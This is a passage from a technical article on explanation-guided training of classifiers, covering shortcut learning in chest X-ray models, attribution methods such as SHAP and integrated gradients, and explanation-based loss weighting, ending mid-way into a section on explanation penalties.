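# Training models on their own explanations: explanation-guided loss weighting and its effect on generalisation

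## What does it mean to train a model on its explanations?

Explanation-guided training is a group of machine-learning methods that use explanations of a model's predictions to correct the model. An ordinary classifier learns from labelled inputs, such as X-rays marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Explanation-guided training adds a record of which parts of each input ought to matter, and compares it with the parts on which the model's prediction seems to have depended. Training then uses the mismatch to adjust the model, in the hope that it will work better on new data. The explanations are post-hoc, meaning that an algorithm computes them after the model has made a prediction, and the model needs no special design. Other names for the practice include model guidance, used by Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*,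 and explanation-based learning, used by Hagos, Belton and colleagues (2023) in *Distance-Aware eXplanation Based Learning*.

### A classifier that reads the hospital's mark

Hospitals take X-rays in slightly different ways, which makes the images differ. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is random guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on X-rays from both institutions reached 0.931 on new X-rays from them, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

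Knowing only which hospital an X-ray came from is enough to reach much of the higher figure. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gives an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions. Its heatmaps highlighted, among other regions, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

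This doesn't yet prove that the pneumonia network used the token, or the hospital at all. A model can encode information about the hospital without using it to make predictions, as the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. Zech and colleagues provide better evidence. They drew training sets of equal size with the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two institutions. When both institutions had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the familiar hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

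In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) directly tested how laterality markers, the small labels that show which side of the body is which, affect a COVID-19 detector. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a million-fold. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect.

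Labels alone cannot rule this out, because the training loss does not depend on how the model arrives at its outputs. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are, and training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce it. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, the loss on that example is −log p, which is 0.11 for p = 0.9 and 0.69 for p = 0.5. A network that responds to lungs and one that responds to the corner token therefore have the same loss if they give the same probabilities on the training images.

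More training on the same kind of data may not help either. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a component of an image model that concentrated on corner text in 61.5% of 200 chest X-rays. After they retrained all the model's layers on X-rays, it did so in 62.5%. Their explanation is that the loss never penalised the model for using the text, because the text still predicted the diagnosis.

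Generalisation means performing well on data outside the training set. An in-distribution test measures this with new data from the same source as the training data; an out-of-distribution test is stricter and uses data from a different source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: the shape of the object, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. An in-distribution test cannot distinguish these rules, because all three still work on it. A simple network learned position, and did no better than guessing once the objects moved. Position was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the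 training data but not in the data the model is later used on.

Testing a model at a new hospital catches only the shortcuts that fail there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning, which their models used, differed between positive and negative images in much the same way in both of their datasets. Chest drains can be a similar shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes how drains accompany the diagnosis of a collapsed lung in many collections of X-rays, because doctors use them to treat it. A model that detects drains could score well at many hospitals and still miss a patient who has just arrived and has no drain yet. This is one reason to examine what a prediction depends on, as well as how often it is right.

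### Attribution methods

An attribution is a post-hoc explanation that scores each input feature, such as a pixel, word or table column, by its influence on the prediction. Five kinds matter for explanation-guided training.

The input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, chose it for training because it is much faster to compute than methods that perturb the input many times, but it describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the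 output from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to fix this. The method needs a baseline input that represents the absence of signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature's value. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

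*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. These changes can depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. For most models, it is only feasible to approximate this average.

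Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, whose layers produce grids, called feature maps, that show where in an image a pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weight each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, add them up and set negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in some of the networks they used.

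Attention weights come from transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image models. At each layer, a transformer mixes information between positions in the input, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mix. Obtaining them takes no extra computation because the model already produces them.

A small model makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose a pneumonia score depends on the cloudiness of the left lung (L), the cloudiness of the right lung (R) and the presence of a hospital mark (M, which is 1 or 0):

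score = 2L + 2R + 3M

A patient has L = 0.5, R = 0.2 and M = 1, for a score of 4.4. The averages in the training data are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, for an average score of 2.3. The input gradients are the coefficients. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value minus its average.

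| Feature | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Right lung | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hospital mark | 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 7 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

All three methods rank the mark highest and are correct, but they measure different things. SHAP assigns zero to the right lung because this patient's right lung is exactly average. With non-linear models, the methods can give different results even from the same baseline. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, while a Shapley calculation assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

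### Reference explanations and agreement

The reference explanation is what the attribution should match. It can be a radiologist's outline of the diseased area, the words a reader highlighted in a review, a knowledge graph that lists relevant concepts, or another model's attribution. It can also be negative. In the loop Hagos and colleagues describe, a user looks at a trained model's heatmap and marks a region to ignore, and the model trains again with that feedback. References that take little effort to make are usually rough. Rao and colleagues use bounding boxes, which take far less work to draw than exact outlines but include some background around each object.

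For images, the common score is intersection over union. The parts of the heatmap above a threshold form a highlighted region, and the score is the area this region shares with the reference divided by the area the two cover together. The score depends heavily on the threshold. If the reference in the toy model is the two lungs, keeping the top two features by integrated gradients (mark and left lung) gives one shared feature out of three, or 0.33. Keeping only the top feature, the mark, gives zero. Hagos and colleagues therefore report results at several thresholds, and separately measure the share of the highlighted region that lies in the reference and the share of the reference that the highlighted region covers.

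The energy-based pointing game, which Rao and colleagues favour, measures the fraction of positive attribution that falls inside the reference, so it needs no threshold. For the toy patient, that fraction is 57% with input gradients, 32% with integrated gradients and 29% with SHAP. Only the attribution method differs between these scores, so an agreement score means little unless the method is named.

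For text, *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks with human-marked evidence, applies intersection over union to words. For models that give every word a graded score, it measures how consistently the marked words rank above the others. If the reference is also graded, as another model's attribution is, a rank correlation compares the two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, if the reference order is left lung, right lung, mark and the model's order is mark, left lung, right lung, the usual (Spearman) correlation is −0.5. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) uses rank correlations of attributions to locate shortcuts in images.

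A model can have low agreement with human markings and still rely on good evidence. The markings in *ERASER* are generally enough to justify the label, but they don't always include all the evidence, so a model may rely on relevant words that nobody highlighted.

The agreement scores above all measure plausibility, so a high score does not show that an explanation is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people because it matches what they consider the right reasons, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model's prediction depends on. An explanation can be either without being the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but they may not describe the classifier they are supposed to explain. In the toy model, an attribution that pointed only to the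 lungs would be plausible but unfaithful.

Checking faithfulness requires an intervention, such as the marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues, and the results can be hard to interpret. Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the text-focused component in a chest X-ray classifier. This changed 5% of the classifier's predictions, but the changes were no more common on images where the component had focused on corner text than on other images. They conclude that other components carry the same information. The result would also occur if the classifier's predictions never depended much on the text, in which case the attention weights were not a faithful explanation.

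### Two ways to use a mismatch

Once there is a number for the mismatch, it can enter training by two routes. Explanation-guided loss weighting multiplies the ordinary loss by a factor computed from the explanations, so that examples with bad explanations count for more. An explanation penalty leaves the ordinary loss alone and adds a term that grows with the mismatch:

weighting: (1 + mismatch) × loss

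penalty: loss + λ × mismatch

The 1 in the first line is one simple choice among many, and λ sets how much the explanation counts relative to the label.

Weighting the loss and adding a penalty have quite different effects for the toy patient. Suppose the patient does have pneumonia. The sigmoid function converts the score of 4.4 into a probability of 0.988, so the loss is only 0.012. Integrated gradients assigns 68% of the attribution to the mark, a mismatch of 0.68. Weighting raises the loss from 0.012 to 0.02, which will hardly change the model. The penalty, with λ = 1, raises it to 0.69, nearly all of it due to the mark.

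For a healthy patient with clear lungs and the same mark, the score is 3, so the model is confidently wrong. The loss is 3.05, and weighting doubles it. So if training treats the weight as a fixed number, weighting works mainly through examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and it has little effect if the training data contain none. A penalty needs no such examples, but the guided attribution method (the one inside the training loss) must be differentiable so that training can compute how each parameter affects the explanation. Rao and colleagues exclude non-differentiable methods for this reason. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* is a recent medical example of training on explanations. It makes class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, part of the training signal instead of using them only for inspection afterwards.

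Researchers used human explanations to train models before these attribution methods existed. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues trained text classifiers using "annotator rationales", passages that annotators had marked as reasons for a label. Ross and colleagues cite that work as a forerunner, but judge that the earlier methods either suited only particular domains or did not fully connect producing explanations with constraining them.

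They also stated the premise behind both approaches, which is that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, making them match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge too. Weighting depends on faithful explanations as much as the penalty does, because an unfaithful explanation would put the extra weight on the wrong examples.

The premise holds in the toy model. The input gradient for the mark is its coefficient, 3, for every patient, so a penalty that drives the gradient to zero removes the mark from the score. The premise fails for the function that flattens out after x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is already zero, so penalising it has no effect, even though the output still depends on x. Ross and colleagues note that input gradients can be uninformatively small far from a network's decision boundary, where its most confident predictions lie.

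## How can explanation errors set the weight of the loss?

Weighting a loss by a model's explanations requires a number for how wrong each explanation is. In *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*, Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2021) get this number by comparing explanations with a chart of architectural styles made by art historians. Other methods compare the model's explanations with one another instead of with a human reference.

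### SHAP-Backprop: weights from an expert's graph

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues train a model to name the style of a historical building from a photograph of its facade. Their main dataset, MonuMAI, has 1,092 photographs of buildings in four styles: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. Art experts marked 4,583 architectural elements of 14 kinds, such as horseshoe arches and portholes. The reference explanation is a knowledge graph that links each kind of element to the styles it is typical of. For example, it links the horseshoe arch only to Hispanic-Muslim, and the porthole to both Renaissance and Baroque.

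The model's detector draws a box around each element it finds and gives it a confidence. The model then adds up the confidences for each kind of element, and a small network predicts the style from these 14 sums alone. This makes the explanation easy to compare with the graph, because SHAP scores 14 named elements instead of thousands of pixels.

For a given style, the graph assigns each element a value KG, which is +1 if the element is typical of the style and −1 if it is not. SHAP assigns the element a value S between −1 and 1, which is positive if the element raised the predicted probability of that style. The misattribution β is the positive part of −KG × S:

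β = max(0, −KG × S)

It is zero if the signs of KG and S agree, and otherwise equals the size of S. Either of two formulas turns it into a weight on the loss:

linear weight: 1 + hβ

exponential weight: e^(hβ)

The constant h sets the strength of the weighting, and the experiments used h = 1. Suppose the detector finds a pointed arch on a Gothic church, so KG = +1. If S = −0.4, meaning the arch counted against Gothic, then β is 0.4 and the weight is 1.40 (linear) or 1.49 (exponential). If S = +0.4, β is zero and the weight stays at 1. Elements that the detector didn't find don't affect the weights.

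The weights can apply per box or per image. If a facade has three detected elements with misattributions of 0, 0.1 and 0.4, the linear per-box weights are 1, 1.1 and 1.4. The per-image version uses the largest weight, 1.4, for all three boxes.

These weights multiply the detector's loss, not the style classifier's. In each pass through the data, the procedure trains a style classifier on the detector's current output, computes the classifier's SHAP values and uses them to weight the detector's errors. The reasoning is that a misattribution can come from a recurrent detection error. If the detector keeps mistaking some Baroque ornament for a trefoil arch, the classifier may learn that trefoil arches indicate Baroque, and weighting the loss on those boxes more heavily should help correct the detector. But if the detector is right and the classifier has learned a strange association, the detector's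 loss is already small, so weighting it has little effect. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues mention weighting the classifier's loss as an option but did not try it.

A graph distance measures how closely the model's explanation agrees with the expert's. The SHAP values for a test image define the model's graph, which links an element to a style if the element's presence raised the probability of that style or its absence lowered that probability. The distance counts the links that conflict with the expert's graph, so lower is better. It ignores the size of the SHAP values.

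| Training | MonuMAI accuracy (%) | MonuMAI distance | PASCAL-Part accuracy (%) | PASCAL-Part distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 86.8 | 0.93 | 82.4 | 0.45 |
| Linear, per box | 86.3 | 0.69 | 79.7 | 0.65 |
| Exponential, per box | 88.6 | 1.16 | 81.0 | 0.55 |
| Linear, per image | 87.2 | 0.55 | 80.3 | 0.42 |
| Exponential, per image | 88.6 | 1.09 | 82.7 | 0.56 |

On MonuMAI, linear per-image weighting brought the model much closer to the expert's graph and barely changed its accuracy. The two exponential versions were the most accurate but agreed with the graph less than the unweighted model did, so better agreement does not explain their higher accuracy.

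The accuracy differences also amount to only a few images. The test set is a fifth of the data, about 219 images, of which the unweighted model classified about 190 correctly, the linear per-image version 191 and the exponential versions 194. Each method has a single accuracy figure, with no spread over repeated training runs, although training is partly random (the SHAP values are estimated from a random subset of examples). Changing the detector to a different standard design, without explanation weighting, raised accuracy to 90.4%, more than any of the weights did.

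Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the difference between the linear and exponential versions to the exponential weight's focus on extremely wrong examples. This is doubtful because, with h = 1, the two formulas give almost identical weights for small misattributions. When β = 0.1, the linear weight is 1.100 and the exponential weight is 1.105. They list all the SHAP values for one sample image, in which the detector had found two elements. Whichever style is correct for that image, β is at most 0.04, which gives weights of 1.040 and 1.041. If the image is typical, distances as far apart as 0.55 and 1.09 are more likely due to chance than to the formula.

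The appendix repeats the experiment on PASCAL-Part, a set of 1,448 photographs of everyday objects with labelled parts. Here the weighting mostly made results worse. All four versions lowered the detector's average precision, from 36.5 to between 32.0 and 34. Accuracy fell in three versions and rose by 0.3 points, about one image, in the fourth. Agreement improved only with linear per-image weighting, from 0.45 to 0.42 (lower is better).

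Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues blame the knowledge graph, in which many objects share the same parts. If the detector wrongly finds sheep's legs in the background of a picture of a person, the error doesn't conflict with the graph, because people have legs too. This is a plausible explanation for why the weights didn't help, but a less plausible one for why the detector got worse. In both experiments, the test images come from the same dataset as the training images, so neither measures out-of-distribution performance.

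### SHAP sample weights and hard examples

Expert graphs are rare, but the method Huawei Sun, Servadei and colleagues (2022) describe in *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks* needs only the correct labels. They train a baseline network, run it on new images and collect the ones it gets wrong. For each of these, they compute two SHAP maps, one for the class the network chose and one for the true class. The more the maps differ, the more weight that image gets when the network is retrained. Images from the original training set keep a weight of 1.

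They tested two ways to turn the maps into a weight:

- The masked difference uses only the pixels that supported the wrong class. It subtracts the true-class map from the wrong-class map at those pixels and averages the result.
- The unmasked version, which they call "localize difference", subtracts the maps at every pixel and adds everything up.

Both add the result to 1. (If the input has several channels, such as red, green and blue, both also sum over the channels.)

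Suppose a picture of a cat has four pixels and the network calls it a dog. The dog map is 0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0 and the cat map is −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0. The first two pixels supported "dog". Subtracting the cat map from the dog map gives differences of 0.4 and 0.2 for those pixels, which average 0.3, so the masked weight is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. The differences for all four pixels add up to 0.4, so the unmasked weight is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

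The main public test was CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The baseline network learned from 20,000 of the 50,000 training images and scored 73.32% on the test set. Huawei Sun and colleagues then retrained it four times, each time adding misclassified images from the remaining 30,000. For comparison, they tried a weight computed without explanations, equal to 1 plus the probability of the wrong class minus the probability of the true class.

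| Weights in retraining | Accuracy after round 1 (%) | Accuracy after round 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 76.02 ± 0.22 | 79.02 ± 0.36 |
| From predicted probabilities | 76.31 ± 0.36 | 78.99 ± 0.39 |
| SHAP, unmasked | 76.65 ± 0.32 | 81.86 ± 0.37 |
| SHAP, masked | 76.69 ± 0.43 | 81.94 ± 0.44 |

The final gain of about 3 points is several times the spread between runs, so it is probably real in this set-up. But the set-up is weak, because its network, a ResNet-18, usually gets well over 90% on CIFAR-10 with all the training images and standard data augmentation. A method that adds 3 points at 79% accuracy may add nothing to a well-trained network, which has fewer errors left to fix.

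The method also improved accuracy on a second task, counting up to eight people in an office from radar signals. The baseline scored 65.81%, and after ten rounds accuracy was about 3 points higher with SHAP weights than with equal weights. Weights from predicted probabilities lowered accuracy in one of the two training schemes.

Is this any different from giving more weight to hard examples? For the unmasked version, the answer is mostly no. The SHAP values for a class add up to the model's output for that class on this image, minus its average output for the class. Summing over all pixels therefore cancels out any information about where the evidence was:

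sum of differences = (wrong-class output − true-class output) − (average wrong-class output − average true-class output)

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so the second bracket should be close to zero. If the SHAP values explain probabilities, this leaves the probability-based weight, which did no better than equal weights. If they explain the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, the weight has the same form but can be much larger. In both cases, the weight measures how badly the network got the image wrong.

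The masked version does use location, but its result is also puzzling. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and an average over hundreds of them will usually be far smaller than a sum over all of them. Taken literally, the two formulas therefore give very different weights, yet their results are within 0.1 points of each other. Shuffling the SHAP weights among the misclassified images would test whether it matters which image gets which weight. Using weights based on the difference in raw scores would test whether the maps are needed.

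Two methods from 2026 also weight the loss by contribution scores, but the scores describe whole training examples instead of input features. *DRIVE* (2026) uses losses to estimate how much each example helps a model to learn a new task and to retain its old abilities, then combines the two estimates into one score that sets the weight. It uses Shapley-style scores only to check these estimates. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) selects and then weights examples for fine-tuning a language model, based on whether a training step on one example would also reduce the loss on others. These scores indicate which examples are useful to train on but not whether the model used the right part of an example, so they can't replace an attribution.

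### SHAPEnforce: reweighting between rounds of boosting

AdaBoost, a classic boosting algorithm, trains a series of simple classifiers and combines their votes. After each round, it raises the weights of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong and lowers the others. SHAPEnforce, a method introduced in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou, 2020), adds an explanation to this update to make the model fairer between two groups of people.

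The explanation comes from a second model, which stands in for an outside auditor. After each round, the auditor model fits a straight line that predicts the classifier's scores from group membership, using only people whose true label is the favourable one (such as repaying a loan). The SHAP value of group membership is then

φ = b × (z − average of z)

where z is 1 for the privileged group and 0 for the other, and b is the slope of the line. The new weight of an example is its old weight times

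(1 − λ) × AdaBoost factor + λ × e^(−φ)

The AdaBoost factor is above 1 for wrong predictions and below 1 for correct ones. The parameter λ sets how much the explanation counts. For people with the unfavourable label, the second factor is 1.

Suppose 80% of these people belong to the privileged group and b is 0.5. Someone in the other group has φ = 0.5 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.4, which gives a factor of 1.49. Someone in the privileged group has φ = 0.1, which gives a factor of 0.90. Training of the next classifier therefore gives more weight to people who deserved a favourable result and whose group membership counted against them.

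This weighting works, but it lowers accuracy. On census data, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, raising λ from 0 to 0.9 reduced the auditor's slope by about 84% and accuracy by 0.02. On synthetic data, the slope fell by about 63% and accuracy fell from 0.828 to 0.75. On a commercial credit dataset, the difference between the groups disappeared once λ exceeded 0.6, but only because every score had dropped below the decision threshold, so everyone got the same answer.

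Hickey and colleagues also tested a penalty version called SHAPSqueeze, which reduced the slope more consistently than the reweighting did. They had expected this, partly because the reweighting is a heuristic that doesn't guarantee any particular reduction. However, the penalty version also used a different boosting algorithm, which may explain some of the difference.

### Weighting features inside the network

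A weight can also apply to the model's internal features. *Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (Jiamei Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) does this for few-shot classification, in which a model must learn new classes from a handful of examples. In the harder, cross-domain setting, a model trained on general photographs might see five images of each of five bird species, then have to sort new images into those species.

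Their attribution method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the score of a class at the output and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share of the score among the neurons that feed into it, roughly in proportion to how much each contributed. In the simplest version, neuron i in one layer receives from neuron j in the next

R(i from j) = R(j) × (contribution of i to j) / (total input to j)

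plus a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The total for neuron i is the sum over all the neurons j that it feeds. A negative result means that the neuron counted against the class.

Each training step then runs the final classifier twice. The first run produces an ordinary prediction, and LRP gives every feature at the input of the classifier a relevance R, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The second run multiplies each feature by 1 + R and predicts again. If three features have values 2, 1 and 0.5 and relevances 1, −0.5 and 0, they become 4, 0.5 and 0.5. The loss combines both predictions:

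loss = ξ × (loss of the ordinary prediction) + λ × (loss of the reweighted prediction)

The multiplication enlarges the features the model just relied on. If the first prediction was wrong, the second is worse, and training corrects those features more strongly. Jiamei Sun and colleagues argue that this keeps the model from specialising in a few features that suit the training classes, and they found that activity was spread more evenly over the features after such training.

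This method works only if the explanations are reasonably good. In two of the three models tested, using the reweighted prediction alone (ξ = 0) made it hard for training to converge and brought little gain. The paper attributes this to the classifier's poor explanations early in training.

The models were trained on miniImagenet, a set of general photographs, and tested out of distribution on images of birds, cars, places and plants. The table shows accuracy with five examples per class for two of the models.

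| Test images | Relation network: ordinary → guided (%) | Cross attention network: ordinary → guided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 58.75 → 59.30 | 63.09 → 66.58 |
| Cars | 38.91 → 39.19 | 41.46 → 43.86 |
| Places | 66.47 → 66.90 | 72.94 → 74.91 |
| Plants | 47.40 → 48.09 | 50.45 → 53.25 |

The cross attention network gained 2 to 3.5 points, well outside the 95% confidence intervals of about 0.4 points, but its accuracy on places with one example per class hardly changed (56.90% to 56.96%). The relation network never gained as much as a point, and its accuracy on places with one example per class fell slightly, from 50.87% to 50.59%. The confidence intervals cover only the variation between test tasks, not how much the results would vary if the same network were trained again from a different random start.

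This is the best evidence of better generalisation among these methods, but we can learn little from it about reference explanations, because the relevance scores come from the model itself and nobody marks which features ought to matter. The gain could also come from a general regularising effect, similar to adding noise to the features. One result is some evidence against that. When Jiamei Sun and colleagues combined their method with another that adds learned noise to the features, accuracy when learning from one example was higher than with the noise alone, rising from 47.35% to 47.78% on birds and from 48.07% to 50.19% on places.

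The same group applied the idea to image captioning models, which sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture because the words often occur together in training captions. In *Explain and Improve* (2020), the group fine-tuned captioning models with reweighted features and no extra annotations. The models became more precise when naming common objects, and the overall quality of their sentences stayed about the same.

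### What a weight does to the model

A loss weight changes how much an example counts, but does not by itself push the explanation towards the reference. Training follows the gradient of the loss, and multiplying an example's loss by a fixed number changes the size of its gradient but not its direction. The example therefore still trains the model to predict its label.

The pneumonia model from the previous section shows why this matters. Its score was 2L + 2R + 3M, where L and R stand for the cloudiness of each lung and M for the hospital mark. With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss for any one coefficient is

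(predicted probability − label) × feature value

and training moves the coefficient in the opposite direction. For the healthy patient with clear lungs and the mark, the predicted probability is 0.953 and the label is 0, so the gradient for the mark is +0.953. Training lowers the mark's coefficient, and a weight of 2 doubles the step. That is the intended effect.

For the sick patient, the predicted probability is 0.988 and the label is 1, so the gradient for the mark is −0.012 and training raises the mark's coefficient slightly. The explanation for this patient was bad, with 68% of the attribution on the mark, so the weight is 1.68 and the coefficient rises by 68% more than it would without the weighting. When a correct prediction relies on the wrong feature, giving it extra weight makes the model rely on that feature more instead of less.

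This supports the decision by Huawei Sun and colleagues to weight only misclassified images. Penalties avoid this problem because they act on the explanation directly. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), a penalty method, instead applies its explanation term only to images that the model already classifies correctly. Penalties can also use SHAP, as in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (2025).

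In principle, a weight can act on the explanation too, if training treats it as a function of the model instead of a fixed number. The gradient of (1 + mismatch) × loss then has two parts:

(1 + mismatch) × gradient of the loss + loss × gradient of the mismatch

The second part pushes the explanation towards the reference, but it is multiplied by the loss. It therefore almost vanishes for confident, correct predictions, such as the one for the sick patient, where the loss is only 0.012. Computing it also requires a differentiable attribution method, which removes the main practical advantage of weights over penalties.

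### Why weights can lose their effect

Even a weight that emphasises the right examples may lose its effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights no longer had this effect. Networks trained with very different class weights agreed on individual test images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

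The reason is that these networks can classify every training image correctly. Weighting the loss matters most when a model has to make some errors, because the weights then affect which errors it avoids.

Some loss remains even then, since no probability quite reaches 1, but the weights fade there too. Call the margin m the amount by which the correct class's score beats the other class's. When m is large, the cross-entropy loss is approximately e^(−m), and a weight w can move into the exponent:

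w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 2 thus has the same effect as reducing the margin by 0.69. The equivalent reduction is 5.5 for a weight of 256 and 0.34 for the pointed arch's weight of 1.40. These reductions are noticeable when margins are around 2. But training keeps lowering the loss by scaling up the scores, and once margins reach the hundreds, a reduction of 5.5 is negligible.

Gradient descent on a linear model with separable data provably ends up at the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, with or without loss weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple argument for why the weights make no difference. A weight of 3 is the same as including the example three times, and copies of a point don't move the widest gap. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role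 of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the theory to non-linear networks.

Wang and colleagues conclude that weights lose their effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. They replaced the exponential tail of the cross-entropy with one that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/m, where m is the margin. With this tail, an example with a weight of 2 needs twice the margin of an example with a weight of 1 to reach the same loss, however large the margins get, so the weight keeps its effect. In experiments on two image datasets, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

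Stopping training early is the simpler remedy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that weights can change when a network learns something, even if they don't change what it eventually learns. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of two others. With an ordinary loss, the network could distinguish the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With a weighted loss, it made balanced progress on all four by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution.

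In practice, training does stop early for many networks. Byrd and Lipton found that loss weights kept influencing a language model for more than 100 passes through its data, while people normally fine-tune such a model for three or four. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so keeps the margins from growing without limit, also preserved part of the effect. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, though the reason remains unclear. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not help. The strength of a loss weight therefore depends on training settings chosen for other reasons.

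Instead of weighting the loss, one can change which examples the model trains on or adjust for the weights after training. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, whereas lowering their weight did not. For linear regression, Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, also find that how often examples appear and how heavily they count play complementary roles. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) compares weighted training with ordinary training followed by an adjustment for the weights. For pneumonia in chest X-rays, the later adjustment gave a 6.96% lower loss, even on the weighted loss that the other model had trained on. Adjusting afterwards suits weights that depend only on the diagnosis, but it is harder to see how it would work for weights that depend on the explanation of each image.

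These results don't affect all the explanation-based weights equally. SHAPEnforce should be unaffected, because the simple classifiers in AdaBoost can't fit all the data, so reducing some errors means accepting others. SHAP-Backprop retrains only the last two layers of its detector, which also limits how closely it can fit. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weights in a similar case, where only a network's last layer is retrained. Jiamei Sun and colleagues change the features rather than the size of the loss, so the argument about margins doesn't apply directly to their method.

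The SHAP sample weights are the most likely to lose some of their effect with longer training, which could shrink the 3-point gain. The baseline network already classified 99% of its training images correctly and can presumably learn the added images too. The weights may still have had an effect because the network's design normally includes batch normalisation.

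## How does a penalty on explanations work?

Unlike a loss weight, a penalty makes the explanation part of the quantity that training reduces. Most penalties have the form given earlier, loss + λ × mismatch, but differ in which attribution they use and how they score the mismatch.

### The loss of Ross and colleagues

Ross and colleagues start from a mask A, which marks the features that should not matter. A(n, d) is 1 if feature d is irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. Their loss has three terms:

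L = Σ −log p(correct class) + λ₁ Σ [A(n, d) × g(n, d)]² + λ₂ Σ θ²

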